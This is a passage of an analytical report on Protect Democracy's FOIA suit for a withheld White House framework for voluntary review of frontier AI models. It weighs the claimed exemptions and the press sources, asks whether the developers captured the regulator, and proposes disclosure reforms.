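In a FOIA case, the agency has to prove that the exemption applies, and the judge decides the question afresh rather than only asking whether the agency acted reasonably. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado described these rules in another FOIA case and added that courts read the exemptions narrowly. Whether courts should still read them narrowly is now less certain, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2019 that exemptions deserve a "fair reading" like any other part of the law.

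The government claims three exemptions for the framework. Any one of them is enough to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three to get it released.

Two further rules help the requester. An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD wrote that it could not separate anything in the 60 pages, a strong claim given that it had just disclosed the document's title and date. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. ONCD reported in March that its response letters confirm it has considered this. A general assurance would probably not be enough in court, particularly for a text that several companies have already read.

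The judge can also ask to see the documents privately. The framework is only seven pages long, so this would be an easy way to check whether officials really cannot release any of it.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. In its letter, ONCD warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase doesn't exactly match any of the three classification levels in President Obama's 2009 order, which apply to information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage".

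Protect Democracy's main counter-argument is that the June 2 order classifies only the tests and the threshold. This is good evidence that the President did not expect the framework to be secret, but officials with classification powers can use them without a specific instruction, and the finished text may include details of the tests.

Officials' handling of the text is more awkward for the government. Axios reported that they showed companies the final version in August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read classified documents. The large developers employ some cleared staff, and officials could have invited only them. But visitors normally leave their phones outside a room where they will read classified papers, so the ban on photographs weakly suggests that this was an ordinary meeting.

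The government does not automatically lose the exemption by sharing the text. In Washington's federal courts, a requester who argues that classified information is already public must point to an official, documented public disclosure that matches what the agency is withholding. Showing the framework to a few companies does not meet that test, and neither does the anonymous White House official's remark to Axios in August that "unclassified" things need not be broadcast. Both are more useful as evidence that nobody had classified the framework in the first place.

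Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to approve each document's classification personally or direct it. The date of classification could therefore matter a great deal, and Protect Democracy can press for that date. If officials acted after August 7, they would have to explain why they came to consider the text dangerous to release after the nonprofit's request, when they had already shown it to companies.

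The claim is harder to understand for the 28 messages, because officials emailed nearly all of them to private companies. The government's best answer is that a full list can reveal more than the separate names, even if a single bank's name is hardly secret. Someone who knew every organisation with early access could work out which power companies and banks lacked it, and the classification order allows officials to classify a compilation for that reason.

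Judges seldom reject a national security claim. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear an appeal, generally accepts an agency's prediction of harm if it is "logical" or "plausible". Protect Democracy therefore has a better chance of showing that officials did not follow the classification rules, or that parts of the text are harmless, than of persuading a judge that releasing the whole document would pose no risk.

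### Exemption 3: the 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell officials about attacks and ways of stopping them. The act exempts two kinds of shared information from FOIA: "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an intrusion or details of a software flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a technique for blocking an attack.

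The framework does not fit easily into either category. The act protects information that companies give to the government, but officials wrote the framework and gave it to companies. A customer list does come from companies, but it describes neither an attack nor a technical defence. The government might argue that early access to a powerful model is a way of defending a network, but that stretches the definition, which concerns measures applied to a computer system.

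The law was due to expire on September 30, a month before ONCD's letter. Protect Democracy had cited that date as a reason for urgency, because GOLD EAGLE relies on the law's protections. The Senate had passed a funding bill that extended the law to December 11, but the House's version did not include an extension. Expiry would probably not help Protect Democracy, because the law's protections continue to apply to information obtained before it lapses, and every record on the list predates September 30.

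### Exemption 4: confidential business information

The government has a much better case for withholding the partners' names under Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper wanted to know how much each shop had received in food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court ruled for the shops, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers seldom publish their customer lists, and the June 2 order promises confidentiality rules.

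Protect Democracy can argue that the messages record a decision by officials as well as information from OpenAI. OpenAI proposed the customers, but the choice of which ones to clear is the government's information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit refused to accept, without better evidence, that the names of companies supplying a drug for executions were commercial information. But the names of a developer's customers are more obviously commercial, and releasing the cleared names would also reveal part of the list OpenAI proposed.

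The exemption may not apply to partners that have announced their own early access, and it may not cover the rest of each message. Officials could black out the names and still release the date, the number of partners cleared, any conditions and the office that sent the message. Those details would answer several of the critics' questions, including whether the partners must report what they find.

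### Exemption 5: advice and deliberation

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal or interagency communications that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD claimed three privileges under it, covering deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President.

The privilege for deliberations lets officials discuss a choice candidly before they make it, but it does not let them keep the resulting policy secret. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears sought memoranda in which lawyers for the national labour board explained their decisions on whether to bring a case. The Supreme Court held that the board had to release memoranda that closed a case, because these were final decisions and the public is entitled to know an agency's "working law". The board could withhold memoranda that sent a case forward, because these were part of a continuing argument.

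By that test, the framework looks like a final decision. The White House said it was complete by the deadline, and the index lists partner clearances for weeks afterwards. In September, an official told Axios that the administration was still working with companies on "the implementation of the framework", and officials implement a policy once they have settled it. A policy in use does not become a deliberation because agencies may revise it later, as they eventually do with most policies. This weakens the government's best reply, which is that the text was provisional and officials expected to revise it.

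The companies' involvement creates another problem for the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), several Native American tribes had written to the Interior Department about how to divide scarce river water. The department argued that the tribes were in effect its advisers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the letters were not internal, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves at the expense of other users.

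OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a similar position in July. Their edits affected how soon they could sell their models and which customers would get them first, and competitors had an interest in the same rules. It would be hard to describe three companies commenting on their own oversight as neutral consultants. The government could argue, however, that they were not dividing up a fixed resource like a river, and lower courts have disagreed about how far *Klamath* extends.

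*Klamath* would help most with a request for the edits themselves, but Protect Democracy did not request them. It helps less with the framework. Officials wrote the framework, so it may well have started as an internal document, but they then showed it to outsiders who had their own interests. An agency that does this voluntarily usually loses the privilege for what it has shown them, and the same applies to legal advice.

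The presidential communications privilege is a bigger obstacle, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts, and *Sears* does not defeat it. It protects communications with the President and with senior White House advisers who help him decide. The government would have to show that the framework was part of that advice, but it looks more like something agencies produced to carry out a decision the President had already made.

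In a similar 2013 case, *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, Judge Ellen Huvelle of the same Washington court ordered the Obama administration to release a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely in the government. She distinguished confidential advice to a president from a final policy that agencies were carrying out, and she objected to governing by secret law. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and it would not help Protect Democracy overcome Exemption 1 because the directive was not classified.

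Protect Democracy will probably not get the whole May 24 draft order, which was written nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes discussion with government lawyers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a draft stays privileged if the agency never treated it as its settled position. The D.C. Circuit has also protected the Office of Legal Counsel's advice, because the office advises agencies on what the law allows but does not make their policy decisions. Protect Democracy could still ask for any passage that officials later adopted as their explanation of the framework's legal basis.

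### Why the President's closest advisers are beyond FOIA's reach

Even a complete victory in the lawsuit would not reveal some of the most important conversations. FOIA applies only to agencies, and Congress made clear in 1974 that the President's immediate personal staff and White House units whose only job is to advise and assist the President do not count as agencies. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), holding that FOIA did not cover notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls as national security adviser. The rule protects the President's ability to get confidential advice and avoids a constitutional conflict over who controls the presidency's papers.

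An office within the Executive Office of the President counts as an agency under FOIA if it has substantial powers of its own. ONCD has accepted FOIA requests and did not claim to be exempt from this one. But ONCD's web page *FOIA and Legal* states that the White House Office is separate and that ONCD does not process requests for it. So a requester can ask for ONCD's emails to developers, but not for the chief of staff's notes on the same subject. Any records of David Sacks' call to Trump about the May order or of Trump's private meeting with Dario Amodei in September are also out of reach.

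Public access to a document depends partly on where it ends up. If a presidential adviser emails the Commerce Department, Commerce's copy is usually an agency record that anyone can request, though the government may claim the privilege for presidential communications. The adviser's own copy is a presidential record. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can start requesting those records five years after a president leaves office, and the president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. For Trump's current term, requests can start in 2034 at the earliest, and confidential advice could stay closed until 2041.

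### Four press claims about the framework

Because the framework's text has been withheld, most of what people believe about it comes from anonymous sources. Some of those sources' claims can now be compared with official documents.

| Claim | Who made it | What documents have since shown |
|---|---|---|
| The White House would not publish the framework | Three people familiar with the discussions, in Axios; people familiar with the meeting, in Semafor | Confirmed: ONCD withheld all seven pages |
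| The framework was unclassified | One White House official, by implication, in Axios | Contradicted by the government's use of Exemption 1, which no court is known to have tested |
| Open-weight models are exempt | Several people briefed on the meetings, in Axios; three people familiar with the policy, in Dahlkamp and colleagues; The Daily Signal | Open |
| Employees would have limited access to a model during its review | No specific source, in Axios | Open |

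The official who made the second claim also told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline. The index supports that statement, dating the framework July 31, one day before the deadline. The second claim may have been wrong, or it may have been true when the official made it, if officials classified the text after August 3.

The claim about open-weight models is the better supported of the two unresolved claims. Several news organisations reported it within about a day, and Axios' sources said the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models already released. Officials were already considering bringing such models under the framework, so the reports may have been accurate in August and the exemption may have changed since.

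An Axios report also gives some evidence of how reliable these sources are in general. On May 20, two weeks before Trump signed the order, Axios described a draft with one part on cybersecurity and another on "covered frontier models". A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as "speculation", but the signed order had both parts. This match does not prove that later leaks were right, but it is a reason not to treat an official's refusal to confirm a story as evidence against it.

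### How interested sources and repetition can mislead

People who describe a confidential document usually have a reason for doing so, and the sources here had different ones. The official who announced that the work was finished on time was reporting a success for the administration. Company staff and lobbyists gain if the public sees the definitions as too vague, because that builds pressure for clearer or narrower ones. One source joked to Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made it, which is a revealing complaint but not a quotation from the document.

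Named sources are easier to judge than anonymous ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Readers can look up the firm's clients and decide how much weight to give him. The article's other source, who said the scheme relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", is unnamed, so readers can't tell whether the remark was a neutral observation or a complaint from a company that felt it had no choice.

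Sources who saw the final text could not copy it, so they were also working from memory. They are likely to remember whether open models were exempt, but less likely to remember the exact conditions on who may use a model during a 30-day review. Some sources may not have seen the text. Axios described its sources on open models as "briefed on" the meetings, which could mean that a colleague told them about them afterwards.

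The claim about employees became more specific as people repeated it. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant, and Nolan cautiously assumed it meant the developer's own staff. By September, Protect Democracy's memorandum to the court referred to "company employees", citing only the Axios article. All three accounts therefore rest on one ambiguous sentence in Axios. That sentence could instead refer to government employees, since Axios went on to describe secure storage and logs of who used the model.

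In its complaint, Protect Democracy described the official's remark about broadcasting as an acknowledgment that the framework was not classified. That is a natural reading, but it means an important part of the group's case relies on what one unnamed official implied to one reporter.

Repetition can also create false precision. The official had said only that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline. Protect Democracy wrote in its records request and on its page about the case that the White House had finalised it on that day, but the government's index gives July 31. The difference is trivial here, but a similar error about a threshold or a waiting period could lead a company to plan its launch around a rule that does not exist.

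A later story is stronger evidence when its reporters have their own sources and learn something new. Semafor credited Axios with first reporting that the framework would stay private, but also spoke to people familiar with the meeting, who said officials had promised a public event later in August to promote the framework. That detail suggests Semafor did its own reporting, but the two outlets may still have shared a source, because someone who attended the meeting could easily have talked to both.

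## Whether private access lets companies shape the rules

Press reports agree that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited the framework in July and that outsiders had no chance to. Some critics conclude that the industry has captured its regulator, but a list of meetings is not enough to prove that claim about cause and effect.

### A strict test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture happens when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims capture therefore has to show three things:

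- what the public interest required, stated precisely enough that someone else could show it to be wrong;
- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Researchers have often accepted much weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the federal commission that regulated railways. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one interested observer expected. An email in which an AI lobbyist boasted of influence would have the same weakness.

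A company's gain from a rule does not prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

Access proves even less, because a meeting only gives a company a chance to persuade officials. They may change nothing, or they may already have decided to do what the company wants. They may also make a change that helps the public, for example if an engineer points out that a planned test would give misleading results.

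Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or replaced them completely. Critics who want to repair the framework imply that capture is weak at most.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for it in the laws Congress passed, but the order behind the framework cites no statute. The closest substitute is the order's aim of making advanced AI secure without holding back innovation.

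### Informal contacts before air-pollution rules

Some of the best evidence on private access comes from environmental regulation, where the records are much fuller. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building. The EPA had logged many of the contacts it had with outsiders before proposing each rule, although the law did not require this.

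On average, the log for each rule listed 84 informal contacts with industry before the proposal, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Another 86 exchanges with industry followed formal requests for information. When the EPA asked for public comments, industry sent an average of 35 per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4.

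Law students then coded the significant changes that the EPA made between the proposed and final rules. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, and rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56). The EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one.

But the study does not show what the private contacts achieved. The researchers measured changes made after the EPA proposed a rule, when companies were also commenting in public. They could not measure the effect of earlier contacts because they had no drafts from before industry got involved. They also assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry, because the EPA seldom named the commenters, and their coders often disagreed on some of the measures. Wagner and colleagues also raise the possibility that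 the EPA proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to have to make concessions. If so, a weakened rule might be close to what the agency had wanted.

Much of the contact also has an innocent explanation. The law required the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants, so the agency had to ask companies how those plants worked. AI officials similarly depend on developers because outsiders know little about unreleased models.

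Public interest groups did influence when the EPA acted. It issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, probably because environmental groups had sued. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry relies more on the companies that already have the information. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the AI framework, which may also have made them rely more on the companies.

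### Lobbying at the White House regulatory office

The White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and outsiders can ask to meet its staff during the review. In the 1980s critics complained that business groups were influencing rules in private during these reviews, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered the office to log the meetings. The log lists who attended and includes any papers they handed over, according to Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*.

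*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) used this log to study 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. For those rules, the paper used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text an agency sent for review with the text it later published. The median rule changed by 11%.

Each additional group that lobbied was associated with an increase of 0.6 percentage points in the share of a rule's text that changed, and each meeting attended only by industry groups with an increase of 2.3 points. The model controlled for the rule's length, its economic importance and how often the office had already reviewed it.

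For meetings attended only by public interest groups, Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect. Their estimate was about 5 points per meeting, twice the figure for industry, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 11 points. *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), the researchers' summary of their work in The Regulatory Review, notes that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, had earlier found that 65% of the people at such meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. The data are therefore stronger evidence that public interest groups seldom attend than that they have no influence when they do.

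Haeder and Yackee measured how much of the text changed, not whether the changes favoured the groups that had lobbied. They give two examples of lobbyists getting something they wanted. In one, a group that lobbied on a drug rule asked for a delay affecting an asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. In the other, a union of administrative law judges resisted a plan to take away the judges' control over scheduling, and the final rule reduced the plan to a three-year pilot.

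The researchers say that the association may not be causal. Companies might choose to lobby on rules that officials were already likely to change. Cass Sunstein contends that the meetings do not influence the regulatory office's decisions, but he ran the office under President Obama, which gives him an obvious reason to say this.

This study was possible only because the government had kept a log of meetings and two versions of each rule. Researchers could compare ONCD's July draft of the AI framework with the final text in much the same way, but neither is public.

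### Studies of AI policy

Research has so far been better at showing how AI companies try to influence policy than at measuring the results. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials think about, as a way companies influence policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy, though many were worried about the industry's influence.

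The interviews took place more than two years before the framework, so they are evidence about methods, not about this case. They also show how hard it is to define the public interest in AI. The experts suggested 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas the classic theory predicts that large companies will seek strict rules to keep competitors out.

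In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways companies might capture AI policy and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call capture an emergency, but state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. A news report that a company lobbied officials also does not show that the lobbying worked.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments from companies and others on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. One worry is "information capture", in which companies gain control by flooding officials with technical material. But among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

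The study is reassuring about public comments, but it does not cover private meetings, and companies might save their most useful information for those. The study also counts citations, but a company's unpublished test results could influence an official more than many journal articles.

### What points towards capture of the framework

Applying the test to the framework requires a view of what the public interest required. A reasonable answer, which others may dispute, is that officials should have enough time before release to find serious problems in any model that is dangerous in cyber operations, however the developer distributes it. The review should not delay useful models more than necessary.

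The Next Web described a mandatory 90-day review that became a voluntary 30-day one, but the leaked May draft was already voluntary, so the documented change is only from 90 days to 30. The full change would be good evidence of capture if companies had brought it about. Lobbying may also have played a part in ending the plan for a mandatory review, since ONCD met industry groups before officials dropped the idea.

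The cut in the review window from 90 days to 30 is probably the best evidence that the industry got something it wanted, since officials made it soon after companies complained about the 90 days. But Trump's worry about the American lead over China may also have contributed. It is unclear whether the public lost anything. Thirty days is enough if the government's tests take three weeks, but if they take two months, the change seriously weakened the review.

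The July edits are good evidence of industry action because three competitors agreed on what to ask for. But without the text, nobody outside the process can tell whether they asked for a weaker review, a harmless change such as a clearer deadline, or even a stricter review. How many of the edits officials accepted is also unknown.

The exemption for open-weight models is the clearest move away from the public interest as defined here. The June order covered models based on their capabilities, and a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. But this change is harder to connect to the companies that edited the draft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the main corporate defenders of open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so an exemption for open competitors would seem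 to hurt them. If the industry did win the exemption, it may have done so through a channel other than the July edits.

Officials also had their own reasons to exclude these less capable models. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that it would lose the race with Beijing.

### What points away from it

Only weeks before consulting Anthropic and OpenAI on the framework, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to restrict a launch. It would hardly have done so if these companies controlled it. But officials can be strict about one product and still be generous in a general policy, and the government's actions in June may have led the companies to press harder for favourable terms in July. Regulators can also favour one part of an industry over another. Amazon's report led to the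 order against Anthropic, though Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want its product off the market.

Companies also wanted different things. According to 高, OpenAI favoured a national standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and would let the government block dangerous models, so a voluntary review was not what it had publicly asked for. Google proposed an independent body, overseen by the government, to check voluntary safety audits. Despite their disagreements about legislation, all three would benefit from a review with short delays and predictable decisions.

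The administration's earlier record is probably the best argument against capture. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that made AI companies share safety test results. His AI plan that July called for fewer regulations, and an order in December targeted state AI laws. These officials would probably have chosen something like a light, voluntary review even if no company had commented on the draft. The framework also adds oversight compared with their earlier policy.

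Companies might have influenced that earlier policy too. Birhane and colleagues point out that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, and Musk reportedly opposed parts of the May draft. But donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so the donation does not show whether Musk influenced the policy.

On this evidence, the industry probably influenced some details of the framework, and the shorter window is the most likely case of weak capture. Nobody has yet shown that the public was worse off as a result. The table lists records that would help settle each point, though some may not exist.

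| Question | Records that would help | Findings that would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Did companies get the window cut to 30 days? | The May 24 draft, messages between companies and the White House from May 19 to June 2, and estimates of how long tests take | Testers needed more time, and officials cut the window because companies objected |
| Did the three companies' edits weaken the review? | ONCD's July draft, the edits, officials' notes on them and the July 31 text | Officials accepted weaker terms against their own experts' advice |
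| Who wanted the exemption for open models? | Dated drafts from June and July, requests from companies, and NSA assessments of open models | The exemption followed a company's request, although the NSA expected open models to become dangerous |
| Were the June restrictions independent of industry? | Commerce's internal reasons for the order and its contacts with Anthropic's competitors | A competitor asked for the order, and officials had no sound technical case |
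| Would officials have chosen a light review anyway? | Policy papers from before the April meetings with industry | Officials planned a stricter review until companies objected |

Even a full set of drafts might not show whether a company's edit changed the final text, because an official might have independently suggested the same change. Notes on why officials accepted or rejected each edit would be more useful than the edits alone.

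### When the government bends the companies

Private talks can also let officials change what companies do. This is easier to show, because both leading developers made their preferences clear in June. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after a legal order, and OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but objected to them.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the American arrangement as a "soft compliance system". Ji thought that once the White House decided a model was a national security risk, its developer could not realistically refuse. So there is better evidence that the government changed the companies' behaviour than that they changed its policy.

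That may be partly because coercion is easier to see. When a company loses a product, its customers notice and it has a reason to complain, but a company has good reason to keep quiet about getting a helpful sentence into a confidential document.

Companies and officials can also influence each other. Haeder and Yackee suggest that officials may give an interest group what it wants, expecting it to support them or at least not criticise them. The two sides seldom say this aloud, but they deal with each other repeatedly and each can punish the other later. A developer might similarly accept a delay to one model in the hope of easier terms in the framework. There is no public evidence of such a deal, but private talks would make one hard to detect.

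Government pressure can be legitimate, since regulation exists to make companies do things they would not otherwise do, but officials may also abuse it by using it for purposes the law does not allow. Judge Lin found that officials had done this when they punished Anthropic for its speech, although that dispute was unusually public.

The Chinese evidence fits this pattern better in some respects. In most of the known private contacts, officials were telling companies what to do. They summoned DeepSeek and Moonshot for questioning, and reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip. No company is known to have persuaded the regulator to withdraw such an instruction.

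China's written rules suggest that companies have more influence than this. The final 2023 measures on generative AI were easier to comply with than the draft, and the export rules proposed in October 2026 were milder than the ideas officials had reportedly discussed with companies over the summer. The government may set the aims while companies negotiate how much they must do to meet them, which would explain both kinds of evidence. In 2023, for example, the CAC relaxed its demands on training data but not on political content.

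Again, officials may have softened the rules for their own reasons. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to compete abroad, and it could have known without hearing from Alibaba that a strict export ban would make this harder. To determine whether the companies influenced the rules, researchers would need the proposals that the Ministry of Commerce showed them in the summer, the companies' replies, and a record of what officials changed afterwards.

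## Proposals for disclosure and public participation

Notes on why officials accepted or rejected each company's edits would do more than further leaks to settle the argument about regulatory capture. No realistic reform would produce all of these notes, but several would produce some, and most of those reforms are based on something a government has already tried.

### A published text with a classified annex

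The simplest proposal is to publish the framework and move its sensitive details, such as the threshold and the test tasks, into an annex for people with security clearances. The public part would list which office developers should contact, how long each stage lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens if officials object to a release. It would also list the reviewers, since Nolan reported that various administration officials, not a single agency, would run the reviews.

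In November 2017, the first Trump administration published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is at least as sensitive as the government's talks with AI developers. Officials use the process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The published charter named the participating agencies, made the NSA the secretariat and listed the factors officials weigh, but decisions about particular flaws stayed secret.

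The White House could do the same with the AI framework within days, because the text is only seven pages long. If officials have classified it, they would first have to declassify the public part. Releasing that part would have few drawbacks, apart from some embarrassment if the text turns out to be vague.

However, officials could move anything awkward into the annex. Publishing the annex's headings and length would make this harder, and congressional staff with security clearances could check whether each passage belonged there.

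### A public log of meetings

A published framework would not show who had influenced it. To make this public, the government could adapt the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. In most of its rulemakings, the FCC lets companies lobby its staff in private, but within two business days of a meeting, the company must file a memorandum that lists everyone present and summarises the arguments it made.

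The FCC's rule also covers telephone calls, and written proposals go on the public docket. A company can ask to keep trade secrets out of the public version, and contacts involving classified information are exempt. Under a rule like this, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had to file their July edits.

The log at the White House regulatory office, which Haeder and Yackee used for their study, is less detailed because it does not summarise arguments. But the 1993 order that created the log also requires agencies to identify the substantive changes made to a rule during the office's review, and which of them the office suggested. An AI log could follow the FCC's memoranda in recording meetings and the 1993 order in listing changes to the framework.

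The President could issue an executive order requiring ONCD, Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA to log their contacts with frontier AI developers, though a later president could cancel it. Congress could make the requirement permanent. Engineers and government testers may talk several times a day during a review, and logging every conversation would waste their time. The log could instead cover only contacts in which either side tries to change a policy, a release date, a list of users or the model itself.

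Companies might respond by writing useless summaries. The FCC tightened its rule in 2011 because many notices gave little idea of what a company had said. Companies might also shift their lobbying to people the log did not cover. A president would probably resist logging personal calls, so David Sacks' call about the May order might not have been logged. But a log would still cover the offices that negotiated the framework and cleared the partners.

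### The entry for August 4

The August meetings are a good test of whether a log would reveal secrets. Schwartz and Palazzolo, citing five people, reported the invitations beforehand in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, and Fortune (2026) named most of the large companies that came. The table shows what a log entry could contain and where each fact is already public.

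| Field | Entry | Already public in |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | August 4, 2026, the White House | Axios |
| Host | Office of the National Cyber Director | Shopifreaks, citing The Information |
| Officials present | Names and offices | Not public |
| Companies present | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, and each smaller company by name | Fortune, and Nolan for Google; the smaller companies are not public |
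| Subject | The completed framework for voluntary review of AI models | Axios |
| Document shown | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026, seven pages | The government's list of withheld records |
| Matter raised by officials | Whether to add open-weight models | The Daily Signal |
| Requests by companies | A sentence or two for each company | Not public |
| Next step | A public event later in August | Semafor |
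| Classified discussion | "None", or "Yes, on the tests" | Not public |

A leak does not declassify a fact, so the press reports alone do not prove that the entry is harmless. But the June order classifies the process for testing models and setting the threshold, and the entry describes neither. The government has already disclosed the document's title, date and length. If someone at the meeting discussed a test task, the last line would record that they did so without describing the task.

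The entry would also clarify which companies attended. Nolan's source said that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's longer list. Axios wrote of "meetings", so officials may have held several sessions, each of which would get its own entry.

Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not seen the framework's details before that day, even though they had edited a draft in July. Perhaps they had not seen the final version. The most useful line in the entry would be the companies' requests, which would show whether anyone was still asking for changes.

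### Delayed lists and regular reports

The government could publish the names of participating developers now, because most of them are already known. Naming the trusted partners is harder, since a list might help hackers and would reveal some of a developer's customers. Publishing the list after a delay would reduce the risk of helping hackers. The Federal Reserve names banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility, the discount window, about two years after they borrow, when the news is unlikely to start a run on the bank.

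For AI, the delay could be six months from a model's general release. By then anyone could buy the model, so a hacker would learn much less from knowing that a bank had early access. Some models, such as Mythos 5, may never go on general sale, so the rule would also need a fixed limit of perhaps two years. Officials could extend the delay for a particular partner if they gave a written reason.

The list would let outsiders check whether officials had favoured companies with political connections, or whether early access went mostly to large firms. Developers would still lose some privacy about their customers, even if the list left out prices and contract terms. In the meantime, officials could publish how many organisations applied, and how many they cleared and turned down. ONCD could do all this itself, though developers might have to agree to the release of names they had supplied in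 confidence.

Regular reports to Congress on the reviews might state how many models developers submitted, how many were covered, how long each review took and how often officials asked a company to delay or restrict a release. Congress already gets a similar report from the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. Companies file most cases with the committee voluntarily and in confidence, and the committee produces a public version of the report with totals and a classified version with more detail.

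Because there are only a few frontier developers, even a total could reveal which company had a problem. Officials could publish ranges, or combine a year's reviews, and keep the exact figures in the classified version.

Reports also need a deadline that someone will enforce. The 2017 charter on software flaws called for annual reports, but the public did not see a yearly count of the flaws the government had disclosed until early 2025. Protect Democracy told the court that the value of the AI records was "measured in weeks". An annual report would therefore be too slow for someone deciding whether to rely on a new model, though it would be more useful to legislators deciding whether the system worked.

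### Public comment and the European code of practice

ONCD could publish the unclassified text, take comments for 30 days and then issue a revised version with a short explanation of the changes. The current framework could stay in force in the meantime, so no model would be delayed. No law forbids officials from taking comments on a voluntary document. NIST did so for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023 after about 18 months of work, two public drafts and contributions from more than 240 organisations.

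Comments would show what each company and interest group publicly said it wanted. Reading them would also take a lot of staff time. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments on its 2025 AI action plan.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best test of open drafting. The voluntary code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and one chapter covers severe risks, including cyberattacks. The European Commission's AI Office invited interested groups and experts to apply to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on September 30, 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text.

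| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 |
| Final text | July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late |

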